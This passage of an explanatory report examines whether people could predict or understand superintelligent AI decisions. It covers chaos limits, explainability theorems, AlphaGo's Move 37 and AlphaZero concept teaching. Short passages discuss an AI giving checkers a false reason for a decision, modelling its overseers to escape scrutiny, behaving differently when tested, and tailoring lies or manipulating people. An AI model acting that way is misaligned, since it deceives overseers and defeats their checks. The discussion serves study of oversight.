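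He then said that if several independent superintelligences competed, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, as it does for people and companies. He also expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This contradicted Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations might go unnoticed because they are too strange to interact with. The expectation resembles the inference about the alien machine, since more matter and energy would help with almost any large goal. But no one has seen such an expansion from elsewhere, so either these minds are very rare or some of them do not expand.

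Bostrom's most ambitious idea was to predict the long-run future from the values of the first superintelligence. He reasoned that people will build it, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. He expected it to keep the most basic of these and to have the technology to reshape the world to fit them. Predicting the future would therefore mean working out which values its builders are likely to have. There might be only a few plausible candidates, and each would lead the world towards the state that best satisfied it. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once history was on one of these paths, it would follow it to the end.

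Predicting a machine's behavior from its builders' values depends on the builders giving it the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail, but thought this would take a serious mistake. If such mistakes are easy to make, knowing the builders' values is of little help in predicting the result. He also recognized that someone could know the universe would end up arranged for the greatest possible pleasure, yet might be unable to calculate that arrangement or imagine living in it. He granted that in this sense posthumans might be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish, but maintained that people could still predict much of what posthumans would do.

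Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, considered a future predictable if people had good reason to give some possibilities higher odds than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI.

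He proposed starting with what such an AI could not do. Under special relativity, a faster-than-light signal could be used to send messages into the past, so physicists have strong reason to think that no one will ever send such a signal. In 1982, two groups of researchers found that quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies unknown quantum states. They used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, which shows that people can find new limits on future machines without discovering new physics. Computer science also provides limits. For example, no ordinary computer can efficiently work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a compressed description of the circuit.

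Vinge had once suggested that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that were not. Nielsen admitted that the limits he had listed might not be the interesting ones, and that he was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economies. Physical limits, such as the ban on signaling faster than light, also don't help people predict particular decisions, such as which drug an AI will recommend to a patient.

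### Horizon or singularity?

Because Lorrey's horizon recedes as people grow more intelligent, he said that the singularity is always in the future and nobody will ever reach it. But he did not expect everyone to advance together. He foresaw societies living side by side that could not understand one another, separated by a kind of extreme generation gap that depended on which version of the software people's minds were running. For people who stay as they are, the decisions of the most advanced minds would still be beyond the horizon.

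Vinge kept the word "singularity" partly because "horizon" made him think of earlier technological changes, which flexible human minds had coped with. He doubted that a person's identity would survive this one, partly because of the distributed computer systems that engineers were then designing, whose processes constantly change. If some of those processes were as capable as a person, he thought, the idea of a lasting self would become very strange.

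In a short essay attached to his replies, Vinge compared the minds of the future to business corporations, which can grow, shrink and break up, and whose knowledge often survives when they lose to a competitor. He wrote that the era of such minds is in a sense beyond human knowing, but predicted that competition in it would be less deadly than competition between animals. He evidently thought he could guess at broad patterns even where he could not understand the minds involved.

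Vinge saw advantages in other names too. "Horizon" implies that change continues, while "singularity" wrongly suggests that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. The commentator Peter McCluskey proposed "the transcendence", which Vinge liked apart from its religious associations.

The debate ended with no way to decide who was right. On its last day Mitchell Porter, another contributor, said that he had found the answers by flipping a coin, and that a superintelligence "really would be fundamentally incomprehensible to human beings".

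### Limits on any intelligence

Later writers took up Nielsen's approach and looked for limits that would matter more in practice. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argued that chaos would prevent a mind from predicting many things, even if it had as much intelligence and computing power as the laws of physics allow.

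In a chaotic system such as pinball, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only eight or nine bounces. Heninger explains that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out even this gain, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and the forecast fails after about as many bounces as before.

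*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) finds the same pattern in an equation simple enough to try on a calculator. Each step squares the current number and subtracts 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the results jump about irregularly. If each step takes a second and the starting value is wrong by one part in ten billion, the forecast holds for 49 seconds before it is off by more than half. A starting value a million times more accurate extends this to 74 seconds. But the numbers always stay between −2 and 2, and someone with a very poor measurement can predict that as reliably as any superintelligence.

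Weather behaves similarly. Heninger and Johnson estimate that weather simulations are useful for about 10 days, after which historical averages for the place and season do better. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research finding that local forecasts cannot extend beyond 15 or 16 days, however much data anyone collects. A superintelligence might therefore forecast the weather somewhat further ahead than people, but it could not predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

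The 2020 paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. It bases this partly on an experiment with the chess engine Stockfish. In 100 positions, once the engine was examining about half a million lines of play, doubling the search changed its move only about 5 percent of the time. But the experiment judged these moves against a longer search by the same engine, so it could not reveal good moves that Stockfish overlooks at any depth. The paper itself mentions that AlphaZero, which works differently, beat Stockfish decisively. A small advantage in foresight can also greatly improve results. The paper estimates that a player who finds a better move just 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games.

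Chaos rules out plans that must run for a long time without adjustment, but it is much less of an obstacle to a superintelligence that can keep watching and reacting. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with factories built to kill everyone. No mind could plan this, because the outcome would depend on something chaotic along the way. But people can influence the weather to some extent by seeding clouds if they adjust what they do every day, and a pinball player can aim for the parts of the table where the ball behaves predictably. A capable agent should therefore prefer plans it can correct, which gives people something to predict about it.

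Human brains may also be chaotic in some respects. Where they are, AI Impacts estimates that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. A superintelligence then couldn't learn how to manipulate someone by testing thousands of sentences on a simulated copy of them. It might still manipulate people well by using general knowledge of what persuades them, as advertisers do. AI Impacts suspects that the limit on manipulation is fairly low, but says it has not checked how well the most effective brainwashing by humans has worked.

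The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that because long-term forecasting is difficult, intelligence matters most for short-term goals. They point to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over the long term. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, because finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world is difficult, and more intelligence still helps with it, even if each addition helps less than the last.

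The table lists what each author expected people to be able to predict. The limit given for chaos in the last column applies to every mind, including a superintelligence.

| Author | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Arbital | That a capable agent will reach a known goal, and some of the means it will use | Its exact actions |
| Finney | Simple facts about posthuman behaviour that matter to people | Most of what posthumans think |
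| Hanson | The general nature of many kinds of mind | Details, more so the further ahead one looks |
| Bostrom | Expansion into space, economic behaviour, and a world shaped by its builders' values | The exact arrangement that would best serve those values |
| Nielsen | What physics and computer science rule out | Possibly the course of politics and economies |
| Lorrey | More and more, for people who advance | Whatever lies beyond each person's present horizon |
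| Vinge | Broad scenarios, as informed guesses | New forms of progress, and perhaps everything that superhuman minds do |
| Heninger and Johnson | The statistics of simpler chaotic systems | The detailed long-term behaviour of chaotic systems |

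## Has anyone proved that people could not understand such decisions?

Nobody has proved this, although several authors have tried and some have proved narrower results. The Deep Blue argument does not settle the question because it is only about prediction.

Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same year as his proof about prediction, makes two claims about understanding. The first, unexplainability, is that no explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system can be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. These claims are almost equivalent, since a comprehensible explanation is one that a human can understand. They differ mainly in the arguments he gives for them.

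Both claims cover only "certain decisions". Yampolskiy accepts that people can explain and understand a tic-tac-toe program, and he is mainly concerned with a superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted domains.

### The mortgage example

His main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgage applications based on 100 facts about the applicant. A complete explanation would list all 100 facts and the network's weights, the numbers that determine how much each fact counts. That would amount to a copy of the network, which would be no use to the applicant. The system could instead name the one or two facts that counted most. But the other facts also contributed, and a decision based only on the ones named might have gone the other way.

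An example with invented numbers illustrates what is right about this. Suppose the program adds up points for and against each applicant and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. One woman loses 12 points for her debts and 9 for her missed payments, and gains 15 from the other 98 facts, so her total is −6. The lender tells her that the program refused her because of her debts and missed payments. A second applicant has the same debts and missed payments but gains 25 points from the other facts, and gets the loan with a total of +4. Anyone who thought the lender's explanation was the program's whole rule would have expected the second applicant to be refused too.

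But the lender can also tell the first applicant that without the missed payments, her total would have been +3 and she would have got the loan. A real neural network does not simply add up points, but the lender can still check such a statement by changing that one entry and running the program again. This short statement is completely accurate, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network.

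Yampolskiy's argument therefore depends on counting omissions as inaccuracies. His own examples of how adults simplify things for children show the difference. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from may hear that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together, which leaves out DNA but is true. A younger child may hear that a stork brings them, which is false. If "100% accurate" means true, short and accurate explanations of the mortgage decision exist. If it means complete, hardly any human explanation is accurate either, since the doctor who prescribes duloxetine also leaves out most of the pharmacology.

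A true statement about what would have changed the outcome does not answer every question. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the program treats people like her, which requires comparing many applications.

### The counting argument

Yampolskiy supports the example with mathematics. To be useful, an explanation must be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. He therefore treats explaining as lossless compression, which is how a zip file stores a document in less space and restores it exactly. A programmer could write the model and its data as one long number, and no method of compression can shorten every number.

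The proof only needs counting. There are eight strings of three binary digits (000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111) but only seven shorter strings (00, 01, 10, 11, 0, 1 and the empty string). A method that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same short version, and nobody could tell which one to restore. The same happens at every length, since there are 2ⁿ strings of n digits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. No method can shorten more than about one string in 500 by ten digits or more.

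The argument shows that every method fails on some strings, but not that the decisions people care about are among them. Suppose a method shortens every three-digit string except 101. If a system's decisions never produce 101, the method works for all of them. Random strings are hard to compress because they have no pattern, and patterns make compression possible. A program that lends money successfully has to rely on patterns, such as that people who have missed payments are more likely to miss them again.

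A string that nobody can compress may still have a simple explanation. If a woman tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down the results, almost certainly no ordinary compression program will shorten the list by much. "She tossed a coin" still explains where the list came from. Nobody could reconstruct the list from that explanation, but people who ask for an explanation rarely want to.

Yampolskiy considers having an AI make only decisions that it can explain. He objects that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best decision, which could be unsafe. This is a real drawback, but people could have explainable decisions if they were willing to accept it. A hospital might reasonably choose a slightly worse treatment plan if its doctors could check the reasons for it.

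### Leaving out detail on purpose

Wolfram's point that people can find out what some programs will do only by running them seems to rule out any shorter account of those programs. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for shorter accounts that leave out detail. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

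Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a rule that described exactly how the coarser row changed. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. They divided its row into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow the much simpler rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step.

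One step of the coarse rule covers three steps of the original. A solid stretch of nine blocks with the value 1 must shrink to seven, five, three and then one, and disappear at the fifth coarse step, which is 15 steps of the original. Anyone can work this out by hand without following the rest of the row.

The evidence is weaker for programs proved to have no shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether rule 146 has one. As far as they knew, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules proved to have none, and the simple coarse account they found for it was trivial, showing only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. They built a better example by running rules 110 and 128 side by side as a single system. Predicting that system in full detail has no shortcut, but it is easy to predict if one looks only at the rule 128 half. They could not simplify 16 of the rules, and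 did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

A coarse account is also useful only to people whose question it answers. Someone can use Rule 128 to work out how long a solid stretch will last, but not to find the value of a particular cell. Similarly, an applicant who wants to know what to change before she reapplies doesn't need the network's weights, but an engineer looking for a fault may need them.

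### Larger minds and longer proofs

Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility comes from his earlier work on possible minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more. By the pigeonhole principle, a person cannot have a separate mental state for each state of a much larger mind, so Yampolskiy concludes that people could never fully understand it.

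People can understand something with more states than a human mind has by learning the rules those states follow. For example, a long enough row of light switches has more settings than a human mind has states, since three switches have eight settings and each extra switch doubles the number. The row is still easy to explain, because each switch is up or down regardless of the others. A larger mind would be beyond human understanding only if its rules were too, and its size alone doesn't establish that.

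Yampolskiy's argument from long proofs is better. He takes the ideal explanation of a decision to be a proof that it was correct. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. The proof is a single sequence of 23 moves if the opponent has only one legal reply each time, but it grows to 3¹¹, or 177,147, sequences if the opponent has three. Checking them at one a minute, day and night, would take about four months. Philosophers call a proof unsurveyable if it is too long for a person to take in. Yampolskiy adds that programmers could in principle rewrite any neural network as a huge collection of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand as a whole.

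A program can check a proof that nobody can read, as with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But a theorem with a long proof may also have a short one. A good chess player might notice that the king is trapped in the corner whatever the opponent does, and skip nearly all of the 177,147 sequences of moves. To prove that people cannot understand a decision, someone would have to show that every accurate explanation of it is too long or too difficult. Yampolskiy does not do this for any particular decision.

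A decision can also be explained without a proof. Yampolskiy applies Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He acknowledges that this correspondence may not preserve what the decisions are about. A system that chose a drug without proof that it was the best one, as the doctor who prescribed duloxetine did, must still have chosen it somehow, perhaps from trial results, and those results would help explain the choice.

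He also argues that people are not smart enough, and expects that they could not understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure how difficult ideas are. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, so no one has been able to test what a person with that score could understand that others could not.

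Yampolskiy also compares people to simple machines that cannot recognise patterns that more powerful machines can. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether all the brackets in an expression match if they are nested deeply enough, though a person with enough paper can. Yampolskiy grants that people with infinite time would in theory be in the same class as superintelligent machines, but he points out that people hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. This supports a limit like the one for Vinge's weakly superhuman minds, whose thoughts are too numerous for people to follow but not of a different kind.

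### Charlesworth's theorem

Yampolskiy also cites an actual theorem, which Arthur Charlesworth of the University of Richmond published in 2006. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, explains it through a contest at solving halting problems. A halting problem asks whether a particular program will eventually stop or run for ever. Many famous conjectures can be put in this form, because a program can search for a counterexample and stop if it finds one. The idea behind the proof runs as follows:

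1. Take any program that tries to solve halting problems, and call it Judge.
2. Write a second program, CheckMate, that asks Judge whether CheckMate will stop and then does the opposite.
3. If Judge answers that CheckMate will stop, CheckMate runs for ever. If Judge answers that it will run for ever, CheckMate stops. If Judge never answers, CheckMate waits for ever.
4. Judge therefore gives either a wrong answer about CheckMate or no answer.
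5. Someone who can prove enough about Judge's answers can work out what CheckMate really does, and so beat Judge on this problem.

Now suppose that Judge is a perfect copy of a person, at least on halting problems. She cannot beat her own copy, so she cannot prove all those things about it. To draw a conclusion about self-understanding, Charlesworth needs the further assumption that fully understanding something in nature requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He bases this assumption on remarks by the computer scientist Donald Knuth and takes no position on whether it is true.

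Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, used a related theorem to draw a similar conclusion about groups. If an AI accurately simulated a particular group of people, that group could not fully understand the AI, however many experts the group included. But he wrote only that the group's failure to understand an AI superior to it "might not be surprising".

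The earlier theorem, read in reverse, applies to one kind of superior AI. If a program correctly settled every halting problem that a group of people could settle, they could never beat it, so they could not prove everything about its answers that the theorem requires. But they might fail only on one contrived question about CheckMate and still understand every decision that mattered to them. The result also doesn't depend on a gap in intelligence, since it applies equally to a dull agent and its copy.

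Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not understand itself could not explain itself. That may be true of a complete explanation of the whole system. But a bank manager can explain why she refused a loan even if she would give the wrong answer to a trick question about a simulation of herself.

In a 2021 survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy marked Yampolskiy's own claims of unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proved, a lower grade than they gave unpredictability. They marked Charlesworth's version of incomprehensibility as proved, noting that comprehension there means producing proofs and playing the halting game. They objected that the 2019 paper defined understanding vaguely and did not specify how to measure accuracy. They added that impossibility results are much less strict when people accept some uncertainty, and that researchers have done little to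 measure the limits of human understanding.

### Newer theorems

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation of an AI as a simpler program that imitates it. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a given job, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the AI must give a different output for at least one input.

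It is almost true by definition that a program simpler than the AI must differ from it on at least one input. If the program matched the AI on every input, it would do the same job, so the AI would be equally simple. One mismatch among billions of possible inputs may not matter to anybody. Rao adds that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be right for one region of inputs, such as applicants who resemble the one asking.

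Rao also considers how the size of an explanation grows with the number of inputs. One way to describe a smoothly varying function is to divide its inputs into a grid and give the function's approximate value in each box. With 100 inputs, each divided into ten parts, the grid has 10¹⁰⁰ boxes, more than anyone could ever list. But some functions have much shorter descriptions. For example, the word "average" describes a program that averages its 100 inputs, even though the program's grid would have just as many boxes.

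In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove more generally that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret the explanation of it, and the explanation is completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation would let a suitable program calculate the probability of each output, for any input, to any precision. The proof does not need a definition of interpretability because it uses only the fact that people cannot read and remember a very long text.

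Their proof rests on an inequality, which holds on average and apart from some small terms:

length of a faithful explanation + surprise ≥ length of the shortest description of the correct output, given the input

"Surprise" here means the number of binary digits needed to identify the correct output, given the AI's probabilities. It is small when the AI performs well. Someone with a faithful explanation could calculate those probabilities, then use these digits to identify the correct output. The explanation and the digits together therefore describe the output, so their combined length cannot be less than that of its shortest description.

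Suppose that describing the correct output takes 50,000 binary digits and that the surprise is 10,000. A faithful explanation must then have at least about 40,000 digits. At eight digits per character, that is 5,000 characters, or about two pages.

People can understand two pages, and in many cases the inequality requires even less. A program can always describe an output by printing it, so the minimum length is never much greater than that of the output. For a mortgage decision, which a program can print as "yes" or "no", the minimum is close to zero. It can be large if the outputs are very long, or if someone treats a huge number of decisions as a single output. A faithful explanation of a large language model might well have to be enormous, but the inequality does not prove this when the model's answers are short.

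The theorem also does not require the AI to be smarter than people. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop aiming for completely faithful explanations and instead explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. They want governments and companies to assume that every explanation leaves something out.

### Choosing what to leave out

Someone then has to choose which parts matter. Brcic and Yampolskiy studied what could go wrong if an AI has different aims from the people who check its decisions. Unless the checkers have a full record of the computation or something equivalent, several explanations may fit the same decision, and they cannot tell which is right. A lender's program might refuse an applicant because of her neighbourhood but cite her missed payments as the reason.

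Brcic and Yampolskiy sketched a proof that the better such a system could model the people checking it, the more bad decisions it could get away with. Yampolskiy had warned in 2019 that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to particular people's limitations.

But the people checking the lender's program can also test its explanation. They can remove the missed payments from the application, run the program again, and see that it still refuses the loan. If they change only her address and it approves the loan, they have found the real reason. This test does not work if they cannot repeat the decision or if the program behaves differently when it detects a test.

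## Have AI systems already made decisions that experts could not follow?

AI systems have made decisions in board games that experts could not follow at the time, though experts later came to understand many of them. Games are good evidence because the result shows who played better. Players can also revisit a recorded game years later to see whether they now understand a move that once baffled them.

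### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned from records of human games which moves were plausible, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals.

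AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side nearer the centre. Players knew the shape well but usually played it closer to the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, which gave Lee the chance to take a broad strip of territory along the side. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. A contributor to *what was so great about move 37*, a LessWrong discussion, says the commentators first suspected a misclick, then admitted that they didn't understand the move, then called it a known bad move, and finally accepted it.

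Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and he lost the game. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) quotes Lee as saying he had thought the program worked by calculating probabilities, but this move persuaded him it was creative.

Dean also reports the best-known statistic about move 37: DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. A game-losing blunder might have been just as unlikely, so the estimate doesn't measure how good the move was or how hard it is to understand.

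In September 2016, DeepMind released commentaries by the professional players Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang on all five games against Lee Sedol and on three that AlphaGo had played against itself, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). The commentaries included AlphaGo's own assessments of the positions as it played. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the second game with KataGo, a different and stronger program. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. This is good evidence that the move was sound, although both programs learned largely by playing themselves and could share a blind spot.

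A Go teacher can now explain the move as a trade, in which Black gives up territory at the side for influence over the centre. The LessWrong contributor was sceptical of such explanations and wrote that the experts "just make mouth noises since their heuristics no longer work". It is easy to find reasons for a move once it has won, and the reason it was good may not be the reason AlphaGo chose it. A better test of whether people understand a stronger player is whether they play better afterwards in positions they have never seen.

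Lee won the fourth game in Seoul with a surprising move of his own, the 78th. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), from 羊城晚报 (*Yangcheng Evening News*), AlphaGo had not calculated this move. It replied with a string of elementary errors and resigned. Lee was the weaker player overall, so one baffling move does not show that a player is superior. A superior player's moves are not always right, either. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* notes that AlphaGo, in its earlier match against Fan Hui, made cautious moves that today's programs rate as inefficient or unnecessary.

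### Did professionals learn to understand, or to copy?

In April 2017, Google DeepMind (2017) published comments from leading Go players on what AlphaGo had changed. Zhou Ruiyang said AlphaGo made players feel freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". Players who feel free to try anything may be playing worse, and researchers have since measured whether their play got worse.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they had the program KataGo choose its own best move in the same position, then estimate the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves, simulating 10,000 patterns of play per decision. Each human move scored 100 minus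 the difference in percentage points, so a move with a 52 percent chance of winning scored 97 if KataGo's choice had a 55 percent chance.

The scores barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. After 2016, that move began to come earlier in the game, even though it should come later as more games are recorded.

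Novel moves also became much closer in quality to familiar ones. Before the superhuman programs appeared, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower on average than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves 1.11 points higher, which cut the difference to 0.09. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply added up, 0.6 points a move would raise a player's chance of beating someone who still played to the old standard by 18 percentage points.

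Players might have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, and Shin and colleagues tested that in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest had improved too.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so there was nothing to memorise. Those moves had also improved.
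- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help, and again found improvement.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that a move copied from a program would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Memorising therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Professionals seem to have learned something general from the programs, but the study doesn't show what. Every professional gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better play. The study also used KataGo to judge play, so players who came to share its misjudgements would have scored higher. Players can also improve by developing better instincts that they can't explain.

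In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, received a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, against the AI program KataGo. The *Yangcheng Evening News* reported that he trained with AI for more than ten hours a day and that 37.5 percent of his moves agreed with AI recommendations, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. Even so, KataGo's third move in the first game completely surprised him. Shin, who lost, said that the move had wiped out all his preparation and that he had even thought of asking to start again.

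In the second game, KataGo opened with one of the long, intricate corner sequences that entered Go after AlphaGo. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin Jin-seo followed it for more than 50 moves without an error. He won that game and the third. The professional Park Jung-sang said in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for a human. Shin was not confident that he could win regularly with two stones. Professionals can now follow much of what the programs do, but they are still far from being able to do it themselves.

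### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players learned from programs mainly by studying the programs' games. In chess, researchers tried to take ideas directly out of AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from the rules alone.

Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of the patterns inside its neural network corresponded to concepts that human players use, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for concepts that people did not have. They published the final results as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Their method had four steps:

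1. Take a chess position, and compare the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one that it rated clearly worse.
2. Find a pattern of activity in the network that is stronger all along the preferred line. This pattern is a candidate concept.
3. Train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that show the pattern, and keep the concept only if the weaker version then does better on new examples.
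4. Discard the concept if the patterns in grandmasters' games can account for it as well as those in AlphaZero's own games.

The third step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the fourth eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than 20 in every 1,000.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts, with each working on three or four. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

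All four improved, together solving 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. One went from none of 12 correct to five, another from four of 12 to seven, and another from three of 12 to five. The last improved only from six of 16 to seven of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster playing White moved his bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to attack a knight, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square when Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the shelter around Black's king, although it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White could give up the queen and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

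Anyone who plays chess reasonably well can follow that explanation, but finding the idea is much harder. One grandmaster described the idea in another puzzle as "hard to spot" even after seeing AlphaZero's solution. Putting the general concept into words is harder still. Schut and colleagues found it difficult to name their concepts without oversimplifying them, and admitted that it may not be clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. The grandmasters learned from examples without being given a rule.

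Because only four grandmasters took part, Schut and colleagues treat the result as a proof of concept. They also mention that the lessons may have made the grandmasters more inclined to look for odd moves in general. They could have checked this by giving some grandmasters ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games to study. They did make that comparison with a weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned considerably more from positions chosen to teach a concept than from ordinary ones.

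Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so their experiment could not show whether AlphaZero also has useful ideas that nobody can teach. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or patterns that fitted only one position, but some might have been the kind of idea that Vinge had in mind.

### Opacity and superior reasoning

Experts may fail to follow an AI system's decision because they cannot see how the system reached it, a problem called opacity, or because the reasoning would be too difficult for them to follow even if they could see it. Opacity has little to do with intelligence. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, which are just as unreadable in a network that plays a game badly as in one that plays it well.

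Superior reasoning is a separate obstacle to understanding, even when none of the reasoning is hidden. The Go program KataGo can reportedly evaluate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If it printed them all in clear notation, a professional player who spent one minute on each would need about 18 days without sleep to read the case for a single move.

An AI decision can be hard to follow because the system is opaque or because it is better at the task than people are. One test is whether the difficulty would remain if the system were no better than a person. It would remain in Yampolskiy's example of a network that refuses a mortgage. Bank staff have decided such applications for generations, and the applicant does not know why the network refused because nobody can read its weights. Yampolskiy used the example in an argument about superintelligence, but it would work equally well with a network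 that made bad loans.

Move 37 involved both obstacles. The commentators could not inspect AlphaGo's workings, but doing so would not have been enough, because they also misjudged a position that was in full view on the board. Hassabis writes that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs, had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply grids of numbers. A mathematician can write out and check that procedure, but how the system came to propose it is obscure, so the obstacle in this case is opacity.

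Small language models are an even clearer case. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes an experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and gemma-3-4b-it, all tiny by current standards. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, some of them from school science. The researchers then asked again, adding a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, right or wrong, that the model had not chosen. They picked out the cases in which the model switched to that option. Most adults could answer many of these questions, so the decision is within human ability, but it is still difficult to find out why the model switched.

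Many supposed signs that AI is exceeding human understanding are of this sort. They are real problems for anyone who has to rely on the system, but they existed when the systems were much weaker and are not evidence that machines have begun to think in ways that people cannot.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

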